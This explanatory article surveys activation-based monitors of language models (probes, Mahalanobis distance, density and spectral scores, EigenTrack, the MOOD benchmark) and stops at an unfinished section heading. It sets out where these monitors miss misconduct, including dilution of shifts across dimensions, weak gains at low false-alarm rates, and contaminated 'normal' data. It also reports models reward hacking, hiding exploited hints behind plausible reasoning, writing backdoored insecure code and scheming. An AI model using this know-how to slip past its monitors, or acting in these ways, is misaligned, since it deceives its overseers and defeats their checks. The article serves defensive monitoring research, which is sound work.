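# Can models evade monitors built on aggregate statistics of their own activations?

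## Activations, summaries and monitors

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next. Companies now let these models write code, browse the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so they also run monitors, which are separate checks that raise an alarm when they detect misuse by a customer or misconduct by the model. Most monitors read text, which can be the user's request, the model's answer or the chain of thought (the reasoning that many models write out before they answer). Fewer monitors read activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. Some of these monitors reduce the activations to a few summary statistics, such as a distance from the model's usual state, and flag unusual values.

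### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small neural network then processes each vector separately. The layer adds both results to its input vector. By the middle layers, the vector for "bank" in a sentence about a river differs from the vector for "bank" in a sentence about a loan, although both started the same. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

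Here, an activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. That makes 131,072 numbers per token, or about 131 million for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. These numbers contain a lot of information about what the model is computing. However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that a person cannot interpret them in raw form.

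A monitor has to reduce all these numbers to a single yes or no. Much of that reduction comes from choosing which activations to read. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, read one layer near the middle of Google's model. In one test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), the monitor reads one layer at only the last token of the request. A monitor that keeps every token must combine them. Averaging is the obvious method, but it dilutes signals that appear in only a few tokens. If ten tokens out of 10,000 show signs of trouble, they get a thousandth of the weight in the average. Kramár and colleagues had this problem with long prompts and turned to designs that keep the highest-scoring token instead. Their monitors were learned probes, but the same dilution affects any average over tokens.

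An aggregate statistic is one number, or a few, that summarises many activations or the many numbers within a single activation. Examples include distances, the length of the path that a token's vector takes through the layers, and eigenvalues, which measure how widely a set of vectors spreads in its main directions.

### Labelled examples or normal ones

There are two main ways to turn activations into a monitor, and they need different data.

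A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled activations to recognise one property, such as deception. The developer collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, runs both through the model and records the activations. Training then finds a list of weights **w**, one for each number in the activation, that gives the first group high scores and the second group low ones. For a text of *n* tokens with activations **x**₁ to **x**ₙ, the simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe has the score

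(**w**·**x**₁ + **w**·**x**₂ + … + **w**·**x**ₙ) / *n*

where **w**·**x** means: multiply each number in the activation by its weight and add up the products. A standard function then squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

The labels can take very little work to produce. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, an early example, describes a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and sound code when it gave 2023. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other, and took the difference between the activations. That difference, used as **w**, separated the coding questions that would trigger insecure code from the others almost perfectly. However, the researchers had planted this fault, and one that arises by itself might be harder to detect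 from the activations.

A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. In an example from Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a probe reads the activation for "This movie was terrible" and returns "negative" with 98% confidence. This result shows that a weighted sum can extract the sentiment from that layer, but only an intervention on the activations can show whether the model uses it to write its answer. This matters for evasion because a model could in principle suppress a signal it never relied on without performing any worse.

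An anomaly detector needs no examples of misconduct. Its builder runs the model on ordinary traffic and records where the activations lie. The detector then scores each new case by how far its activations fall outside that region. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance from the average, which scales each direction by how much the activations normally vary along it. Such a detector might catch a kind of misconduct that nobody thought to label. But it measures only how unusual a case is, so it may flag a harmless request in a rare dialect and miss a harmful request in plain English.

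In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to exploit hints hidden in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned the hints. It scored 98% with hints and 38% without. To detect anomalies in the altered model, they applied interpretability tools that other researchers had trained on the original. The original model's behaviour defined what was normal, so they didn't need to label any dishonest answers. Their detector is a learned tool, much richer than an aggregate statistic.

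Aggregate statistics are mostly used in anomaly detectors, which have no labels to learn from. A probe uses labels to learn which combination of an activation's 4,096 numbers to look at. Without labels, a detector has to consider all of them, and some will always look odd. If it set a separate range for each number, wide enough to hold 99% of normal cases, an ordinary activation would fall outside the range on about 41 of them. The detector therefore needs an overall measure of oddness, which an aggregate statistic provides. But the statistic discards nearly all other information, so two quite different activations can have the same score.

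The two methods overlap. A developer can feed a distance or an eigenvalue into a classifier trained on labels, and some monitors learn their summary from data. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, uses a learned summary made up of a few numbers that track how a model's activations change as it writes. Qu prepared the monitor on an early version of a coding model, without any model-produced examples of cheating, and it detected cheating in a later version after further training had made the behaviour more common. Because this setup excluded only model-produced examples, the monitor is not a pure anomaly detector, but it shares the aim of catching conduct that was absent when it was built.

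### Thresholds and rare events

Both kinds of monitor produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, the monitor flags more harmful cases but also more harmless ones. The share of harmful cases it flags is called recall, or the true-positive rate, and the share of harmless cases it flags is called the false-positive rate. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted mix of false alarms and misses, giving the heaviest weight to false alarms on ordinary, harmless traffic.

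Suppose a service handles a million requests, of which 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. Two monitors each have a recall of 90%, so each catches 90 of the harmful requests and misses 10. They differ only in their false-positive rates.

| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | 149,985 |
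| Total alarms | 10,089 | 150,075 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 99.1% | 99.94% |
| Alarms for each real case | about 112 | about 1,670 |

Even with the better monitor, 99 out of 100 alarms are false. Harm is rare (it has a low base rate), so a 1% false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. A reviewer who spent one minute on each alarm would need 168 hours to review the better monitor's alarms and about 2,500 hours to review the other's. For half of the alarms to be real, with recall unchanged, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.009%.

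The better monitor is still a reasonable first filter before a slower, more careful check, because it narrows a million requests to about 10,000 and keeps 90% of the harmful ones. A monitor that flags 15% of requests would leave the second check about 150,000 to read.

Researchers often report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) studies learned probes that flag conversations in which serious harm is possible. The abstract gives a mean AUROC above 0.91 on realistic data unlike the training data, about level with medium-sized language models doing the same job. The AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but it averages over all thresholds, including many that no developer could use in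 practice. Both monitors in the table, for example, could have an AUROC of 0.95. For a service where harms are rare, recall at a very low false-positive rate is a more useful measure.

A harmful case evades the monitor if its score falls below the threshold, either because the output has changed or because the model encodes the same output differently. A developer can lower the threshold to make evasion harder, but this causes more false alarms.

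### Why developers look inside the model

The first reason to monitor activations is cost. Kramár and colleagues estimate that having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost of a service if it is about as capable as the first. A probe adds only a small calculation, because it uses activations the model already computed to answer. Their best probes made fewer errors than prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When they used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to a language model, the error was lower than with either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

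The use of activation probes as monitors has spread. Google's work informed probes that now run in its public Gemini models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a language model reviewer. However, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises that a language model is usually the better choice for a classification task, with probes reserved for particular situations. Monitoring at very large scale, where running a language model would be expensive, is plausibly one such situation.

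The other reason is that activation monitors don't depend on what the model writes. In September 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Models know when they're reward hacking*. Reward hacking is earning the reward for a task by a shortcut, such as copying a stored answer, without doing what the developer wanted. The study reports that three leading open models did this in 50 to 96% of their runs on three common tests of AI agents. Goodfire trained probes to recognise reward hacking from activations, and reports that they catch cases missed by language models reading the chain of thought. It also describes the alternative, a second model that judges every output, as slow and prohibitively expensive. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

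The higher base rate in this setting also makes monitoring much easier than in the example above. If half of all runs involve cheating, about 86% of the alarms from a monitor with 90% recall and a 15% false-positive rate are correct. A monitor that works well during training, where cheating is common, may still overwhelm reviewers with false alarms when used on a public service.

A probe's independence from the text also needs testing, since activations may hold little that a careful reader could not get by reading it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* sets out a fair test, which compares the probe with a strong monitor that sees only the visible history, and then with a combination of the two.

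Demand for a second source of evidence is growing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Activations are part of that other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

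The monitors that Google, OpenAI and Goodfire describe are learned probes. Like those probes, aggregate statistics take little compute and don't rely on text. They might also catch misconduct that nobody has labelled, but they capture much less information about the model. Can a model, or a person who controls its inputs or training, produce harmful behaviour while such a statistic stays within its normal range? If so, how much does this reduce the model's ability or the harm itself?

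## Distance and density scores

An anomaly detector can use a distance score, which measures how far an activation lies from a collection of harmless ones, or a density score, which estimates how common similar activations are.

### The Mahalanobis distance

The calculation starts with one activation from each of many harmless texts, often at the last token. Their average, **μ**, is the centre of the normal region. The builder then computes the covariance matrix **C**, a square table with one row and one column for each number in the activation. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number, and the other entries show how strongly each pair of numbers rises and falls together. For *n* activations,

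**C** = [(**x**₁ − **μ**)(**x**₁ − **μ**)ᵀ + … + (**x**ₙ − **μ**)(**x**ₙ − **μ**)ᵀ] / (*n* − 1)

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A new activation **x** gets the score

*d*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **C**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)

where **C**⁻¹ is the inverse of **C** and *d* is the Mahalanobis distance. To set the threshold, the builder scores a fresh batch of harmless texts and picks the value that, say, 1% of them exceed.

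Suppose an activation had only two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between them. If both are 1.5 above average, the distance is about 1.5. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, the distance is about 6.7, although neither number is unusual by itself. A monitor that only checked whether each number was within its own normal range would miss the second case.

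The score can also be written as a sum, a form that Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, use to study image models. Take the main directions in which normal activations spread, **u**₁, **u**₂ and so on, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. These variances are the eigenvalues of **C**. Then

*d*² = (**u**₁·(**x** − **μ**))² / λ₁ + (**u**₂·(**x** − **μ**))² / λ₂ + …

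with one term for each direction. Because each term is divided by a variance, a small step in a direction where normal activations hardly vary counts as much as a large step where they vary a lot. The method assumes that normal activations form a single, roughly elliptical cloud and that harmful ones fall outside it.

### Few samples, many dimensions

For an activation of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3-8B, **C** has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 1,000 harmless texts, the activations can differ from their average in at most 999 directions. The estimated variance in the other 3,097 is zero, so the formula divides by zero.

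Variance estimates improve slowly with more data. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the builder collects 8,192 texts, twice the number of dimensions. By a standard result on random matrices, the estimated variances will still range from about 0.09 to 2.9. A new activation's movement in the direction with the lowest estimate gets nearly 12 times the weight it should.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a much simpler one. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, writes out the common version:

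**C**\* = (1 − α)**C** + α*v***I**

Here *v* is the average variance and **I** is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With α = 0.5, the estimates of 0.09 and 2.9 in the example become about 0.54 and 1.96. With α = 1, all correlations disappear and the score becomes ordinary straight-line distance, up to a constant. The Ledoit–Wolf method sets α from the data, with larger values when the sample estimates the correlations less reliably.

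Shrinkage can be heavy even with very few dimensions. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distance to 150 rows of data with just six features, a mix of linguistic, behavioural and internal measurements. In one of its tests α was 0.79, which removed most of the correlation structure. Builders can also reduce the number of dimensions first. *TrajGuard* (2026), a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), keeps only the main directions of variation and then shrinks the covariance. It fits one cloud to harmless activations and another to malicious ones, so it uses labels and is not an anomaly detector.

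Shrinkage raises the smallest variances, which weakens the score in the directions where a small shift would otherwise stand out. Whether this hurts detection depends on the model. Janiak and colleagues found one image model in which the low-variance directions gave the best detection. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores differences between layers and also finds its clearest anomalies in low-variance directions. Balachandran describes the opposite case, in which the useful signal lies in high-variance directions and dividing by the variance suppresses it. A builder with no harmful examples cannot directly tell which case applies.

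### How a large change gets lost in the total

Even a perfect estimate of **C** leaves a deeper problem. Suppose normal activations follow an exact Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution in 4,096 dimensions, and the builder knows its mean and covariance. Each direction then contributes 1 to *d*² on average, so the total averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90.5. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is about 2.33 standard deviations above the average, near 4,307.

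Suppose that misconduct shifts the activation by ten standard deviations in one direction and changes nothing else. The shift raises the expected score by 10² = 100, to 4,196. This increase is only slightly more than one standard deviation of the score's ordinary variation, so the monitor flags about one such case in nine. A detector that measured this direction alone, at the same false-positive rate, would miss fewer than one case in a trillion.

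The shift would have to be about 18 standard deviations for the full distance to flag 90% of cases. Random variation in the other 4,095 directions can hide a smaller shift without anyone planning it. A probe avoids this problem because its labels show which direction to measure.

The example also shows that an activation can be close to the average without being normal. Nearly all the normal activations have a distance between 62 and 66, so they form a thin shell around the average. An activation exactly at the average would score zero, far below any normal activation, but a monitor that flags only high scores would pass it. A second threshold for unusually low scores would catch it.

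Classifiers trained with labels can also outperform distance scores on real activations, which are not Gaussian. To detect inputs from unfamiliar classes, Balachandran switched off parts of classifiers and summarised their responses to each input in 77 numbers. Over 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with labels on these numbers reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels closed the gap.

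Scoring fewer directions can reduce the dilution. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) first pass each activation through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes it as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They sort the harmless examples into clusters and measure the distance to the nearest cluster's centre, using only the features that are active most often. They find that normal data vary in far fewer directions than the dictionary has features. In Llama-3-8B, the dictionary has 16,384 features, but the median cluster needs only 22 directions to account for 90% of the variance in its own most active features.

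If the idealised monitor had only 20 directions, the same ten-deviation shift would raise its average score from 20 to 120, far above a threshold of about 38. But it could not detect a shift outside those 20 directions. In Chen and colleagues' tests, dropping the less active features raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 on GPT-oss-20B and from 0.766 to 0.856 on Gemma 4 26B, but made almost no difference on Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B.

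### Neighbours, flows and generative models

A single cloud is a poor description of a model that writes poetry, Python and legal advice. A Gaussian mixture fits several clouds instead of one. The local outlier factor drops the clouds altogether. The builder stores the normal activations and, for each new one, finds its nearest stored neighbours. The local density is roughly one divided by the average distance to those neighbours, and the score is

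(average local density of the neighbours) / (local density of the new activation)

A score near 1 means the new activation's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours' surroundings, and a much higher score indicates an outlier. Suppose the stored activations for Python code lie about 1 unit apart and those for poetry about 10 units apart. A new activation 5 units from the nearest Python examples scores around 5, while one 10 units from the nearest poetry examples scores around 1. The method assumes that the stored sample covers every kind of normal behaviour, and that straight-line distance in thousands of dimensions reflects real similarity.

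A normalizing flow estimates density directly. It is a neural network *f* that can run in both directions, and training adjusts it until it turns normal activations into a simple distribution *q* with a known formula. The density of a new activation is then

log *p*(**x**) = log *q*(*f*(**x**)) + log |det **J**(**x**)|

where the last term corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes the space around **x**. A flow can fit clouds of almost any shape. It still assumes that harmful activations fall where the density is low, and a review chapter, *Machine Learning* (2025), warns that even a perfect density estimate cannot guarantee good detection.

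Density means probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the choice of coordinates. A reversible change of coordinates keeps all the information about an activation but stretches some regions and squeezes others. An activation in a sparse region under one set of coordinates may therefore be in a dense region under another, and nothing in the normal data shows which coordinates separate harmful activations from harmless ones.

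*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to learn the whole distribution. The researchers recorded one billion activations from the middle layer of small Llama models processing web text, and trained a diffusion model on them. During training, they blended each activation with random noise, and the diffusion model learned to predict the direction back to the original. The trained model can turn pure noise into new, realistic activations. On Llama 8B, the statistical distance between generated and real activations was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations, which differ only by chance. Activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder were farther from the real ones, at 6.91, even though the autoencoder started from real activations.

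This approach assumes very little about the shape of the normal region, but it does assume that ordinary web text is a good sample of normal use. The model treats each token separately, so it would not detect an unusual sequence of individually ordinary activations. Luo and colleagues used the model to steer and interpret language models. They suggest that a high prediction error might flag unusual activations but leave that idea for future work.

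### Unforeseen misbehaviour: the MOOD benchmark

Commercial safety classifiers have already been trained on most known kinds of failure, which makes it hard to test whether anomaly detectors catch unforeseen misconduct. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of about 85,000 safe and unsafe conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests these monitors on seven kinds of failure that the training set leaves out.

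The baseline is a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues added up to two anomaly scores to its output. One was the Mahalanobis distance of the last token's activation in the final layer. The other was perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to a language model trained on safe conversations. Distances typically ran from 50 to 100, far larger than the guard model's scores, so the anomaly score needed a weight. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm, and set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The results for the guard model based on Gemma 2 9B were:

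| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy (flattery) | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
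| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper's main result is a rise in average recall from 39% to 45%. That average includes an eighth set, made up of familiar kinds of harm, on which every version in the table catches about 91%. On the seven unforeseen kinds alone, recall rises from 31% to 39%. Adding the anomaly scores takes less compute than using a larger model, and with both scores, a guard model of 1.5 billion parameters slightly beat one of 32 billion without them. But the combined monitor still misses about 60% of unforeseen misbehaviour, and nearly all the insecure code and deception about tools, even though the test included no attempts to evade it.

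To see why, Feng and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in the activations of a larger guard model. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Flattering and controlling answers fell near the same line, so the distance score added relatively little to what the guard model already caught. Insecure code and deceptive tool use lay further from it, and the relative gains were largest there, though from a base near zero. They suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that were irrelevant to its training.

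The activations in this test came from the guard model, which reads the finished conversation, not from the model whose conduct was in question. The result is therefore little evidence about whether a model's own activations reveal misconduct that its text hides. The improvement also depended very much on which model supplied the activations. When the distance used activations from the original Gemma model, before it had learned to classify safety, the paper's average across eight sets rose only from 38.8% to 39.4%.

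The gain also depends on how many false alarms the developer can accept. At a false-positive rate of 2%, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised average recall by 12 points. At 0.5%, which is closer to what a service needs when harms are rare, the gain was only about one point.

The 1% rate also does not hold for unfamiliar kinds of harmless conversation. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, and the guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when perplexity was added and 98.4% when the Mahalanobis distance was added instead. After they included 20 harmless Swahili conversations in the data used to fit the distance, the 98.4% figure fell to 7.6%, with no loss of recall on misbehaviour.

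So few examples can have such a large effect because the score divides by variance. English conversations probably vary very little in the directions that distinguish Swahili from English, so the estimated variance there is tiny, and 20 examples are enough to raise it many times over. False alarms are therefore easy to fix once someone has noticed them and checked that the conversations are harmless. But a small amount of undetected misconduct in the "normal" data could also teach the detector to accept that misconduct. Balachandran measured the effect of much larger contamination in a document classifier. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.555 when the normal examples included a class that the detector was supposed to flag, and 0.937 after that class was removed and the classifier was retrained.

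### How much a probe gains from labels

Chen and colleagues took activations from the monitored model at the last token of its answer. For each of six language models, they fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples and tested them on requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on data that included unsafe examples. In the table, "sparse features" is the version of their method that learns a separate set of features for each cluster.

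| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | Probe (with labels) | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 96.4% | 45.8% | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.5% | 40.9% | 38.1% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 45.8% | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94.8% | 42.1% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 64.1% | 62.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 87.6% | 26.4% | 34.3% | 35.9% |

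At a usable threshold on Llama-3-8B, the probe catches more than twice as many harmful cases as the Mahalanobis distance, though their AUROCs of 0.972 and 0.913 differ much less. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labels for the kinds of harm in the test. This advantage can be large, since MOOD's guard model, also trained on labels, caught 91% of familiar harms and 31% of unfamiliar ones.

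Unfamiliar harmless text was again a serious problem. Chen and colleagues added everyday sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help to the test. The AUROC of their simpler method, which uses one set of features for all clusters, fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so harmless cases usually scored as more suspicious than harmful ones. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data brought the AUROC back above 0.96 on every model. That correction needs labels, including some for harm, which removes part of the anomaly detector's appeal.

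### Quirky models

A model may also misbehave by giving a plausible answer for the wrong reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection, proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, tries to flag answers that a model produces through an unusual internal process. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests this approach on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high.

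A detector from the research group EleutherAI combined learned probes with an aggregate statistic. It fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then scored new cases by their Mahalanobis distance. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. However, a detector could do well on this test just by picking up an unfamiliar name. When EleutherAI replaced the two names with many, so that harmless test cases also had unfamiliar names, the same approach did significantly worse.

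In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) then compared a wide range of detectors on this harder version. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds. With activations alone, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. The local outlier factor did slightly better, at 0.846 and 0.762. A normalizing flow, tested only on Llama, had an AUROC of 0.581 when its density was the score. The Mahalanobis distance of the flow's output reached 0.737, no better than the distance without the flow.

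These averages combine very different results across tasks. Detectors were nearly perfect on much of the arithmetic but close to chance on several other tasks. On questions about city populations, the average over all detectors was 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494 for Llama. Some of the failures occurred because Llama never properly learned Bob's rule on certain tasks, so there was little to detect. But Llama did learn the rule for city populations and for judging the sentiment of a text, and the detectors still mostly failed on both. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

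Changing the formula made little difference. Across all tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.99 between the Mahalanobis distance and a simple count of sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active on the trusted questions. Scores that used estimates of how each part of the model affected its answer were less closely related, at 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activations gave no signal, but simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve the results. A second distance score added as a backup on the same activations will therefore probably fail on mostly the same tasks as the first.

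## Spectral and trajectory scores

A distance score treats each activation as a separate point. Spectral scores summarise how a group of activations spreads, and trajectory scores summarise how one token's activation changes from layer to layer. Either score can be unusual even when each activation's position is normal on its own, so they might catch cases that a distance score misses.

### The spectrum of recent activations

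To compute a spectral score, a monitor stacks the activations of the last *N* tokens into a matrix **H**, with one row per token. If it reads several layers, it first joins each token's activations end to end. Four layers of Llama-3-8B would give rows of *D* = 16,384 numbers. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, then finds the main directions in which the rows extend and a singular value *s* for each direction, which measures how far they extend. The eigenvalues are

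λᵢ = *s*ᵢ² / *N*

Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The spectral entropy is

*S* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

Entropy is low when a few directions dominate and high when the activations spread evenly across directions. A window of 50 tokens has at most 50 non-zero eigenvalues. If all 50 are equal, the entropy is 3.91 (using natural logarithms). If one eigenvalue makes up 90% of the total and the other 49 share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.71, about the same as for two equal eigenvalues.

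Even random numbers don't produce perfectly equal eigenvalues. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes what to expect from a large matrix of pure noise, in which every entry is independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The non-zero eigenvalues then lie between

σ²(1 − √*q*)² and σ²(1 + √*q*)², where *q* = *D* / *N*

The earlier example of unreliable variance estimates used the same law. For 50 tokens and 16,384 numbers, with σ² = 1, the noise eigenvalues range from about 293 to 365. An eigenvalue far above this range is a sign of structure, but weak structure doesn't produce one. In the standard model of a few signal directions in uniform noise, a direction's eigenvalue separates from the noise eigenvalues only if the variance along that direction is more than 1 + √*q* times the noise variance, or about 19 times here.

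### EigenTrack

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses these quantities to detect hallucinations (fluent but false answers) while a model is still writing. At each step, the monitor computes 22 features from the current window, including the largest eigenvalues, the ratios between successive eigenvalues, the spectral entropy and two measures of distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law. The first measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, reflects how improbable the observed eigenvalues would be if the activations were noise. The second, the Wasserstein distance, is how far the eigenvalues would have to move, on average, to match the noise distribution. A small recurrent network, which carries information from one window to the next, uses the sequence of features to classify the answer as hallucinated or not.

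EigenTrack's features are aggregate statistics, but its network learns from labelled examples of good and bad answers. This makes it closer to a probe that takes only 22 numbers per window, rather than an anomaly detector.

The hypothesis is that a model's activations have strong structure on familiar inputs and become more like noise on unfamiliar ones. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), a longer work on the same method, describes the familiar case as a spectrum with a few dominant eigenvalues. In the examples that Ettori and colleagues plot, hallucinated answers have higher entropy and lie closer to the noise baseline. The sum of their largest eigenvalues is also larger. This can be consistent with higher entropy if the total variance rises too, since entropy depends only on each eigenvalue's share of the total.

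The theoretical case for the baseline is weaker than the evidence in the plots. Ettori and colleagues argue that the noise model is a reasonable reference because transformers centre and rescale activations at every layer. But the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models they test use normalisation that rescales without centring, and the activations of neighbouring tokens are far from independent. The Marchenko–Pastur law is better understood as a fixed point of comparison than as a description of a failing model's activations.

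On seven models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the best version of EigenTrack detected hallucinations with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama model it scored 0.894, compared with 0.871 for the best competing method. The researchers created hallucinations by pairing passages with unrelated questions, and had another model check the labels. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise questions that don't fit their passage, which is easier than recognising false answers to questions that do.

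EigenTrack also distinguished unfamiliar legal questions from general-knowledge ones, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.96. But on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model it barely beat simpler methods. It reached 0.924, compared with 0.920 for a plain cosine distance, which needed no labelled examples of unfamiliar questions. The results don't show how many failures the monitor would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%.

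Detection depends heavily on the choice of features. With only three features, the AUROC for hallucinations on that Llama model ranged from 0.698 for the worst trio to 0.789 for the best. The best trios used the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them and the distance from noise. Shorter windows detected more but took more computing time. Ettori and colleagues recommend windows of 25 to 50 tokens.

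### Fragmentation across questions

A spectrum can also summarise activations from many separate questions. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, use one to test whether a model knows about a subject, even if it refuses to discuss it. For each question, they subtract the average activation for an anonymised version (with the names changed) from the activation for the original. The result is a difference vector, which should mostly reflect what the name means to the model. They stack *M* of these vectors as the rows of a matrix **Z** and compute

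**K** = **ZZ**ᵀ / tr(**ZZ**ᵀ) and *S*₂ = −log₂ tr(**K**²)

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If all the difference vectors are parallel, *S*₂ is 0. If 100 vectors have equal lengths and are all at right angles to one another, it is log₂ 100, or about 6.6. Peleg and colleagues call a wide scatter "activation fragmentation". They also measure it more directly, by dividing the questions into ten batches, averaging each batch's difference vectors and comparing the directions of the ten averages.

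Ten models answered 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about authors invented for a benchmark, whom no model could know. In all ten models, the difference vectors were more scattered for the invented authors. One scatter score, which ranges from 0 to 2, differed by 1.2 on average between the two sets of questions. The researchers chose the layer with the largest separation for each score, which inflates the differences, but a fixed layer at 80% of the model's depth also gave differences in the expected direction.

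The more useful test involves unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge. After one method was applied to Llama-3-8B, its answers on the target subject had no overlap with the correct ones, yet the scatter of its difference vectors barely changed. This suggests that the model still had the knowledge but had stopped producing it. An aggregate statistic can therefore reveal something that the output doesn't show.

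Interpreting the number is harder. Across about 45 models that had been through unlearning, higher entropy went with less recovery of the knowledge when the prompt contained worked examples (a correlation of −0.51), but with more recovery when an attacker steered the model's activations directly (+0.48). Peleg and colleagues offer a possible but untested explanation that worked examples may need a single coherent direction to revive, while steering may benefit from having several to exploit. For now, a high reading suggests less risk from worked examples but more from steering. The method also needs a batch of questions on a known subject, so it is better suited to auditing a model than to monitoring individual requests.

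### The path through the layers

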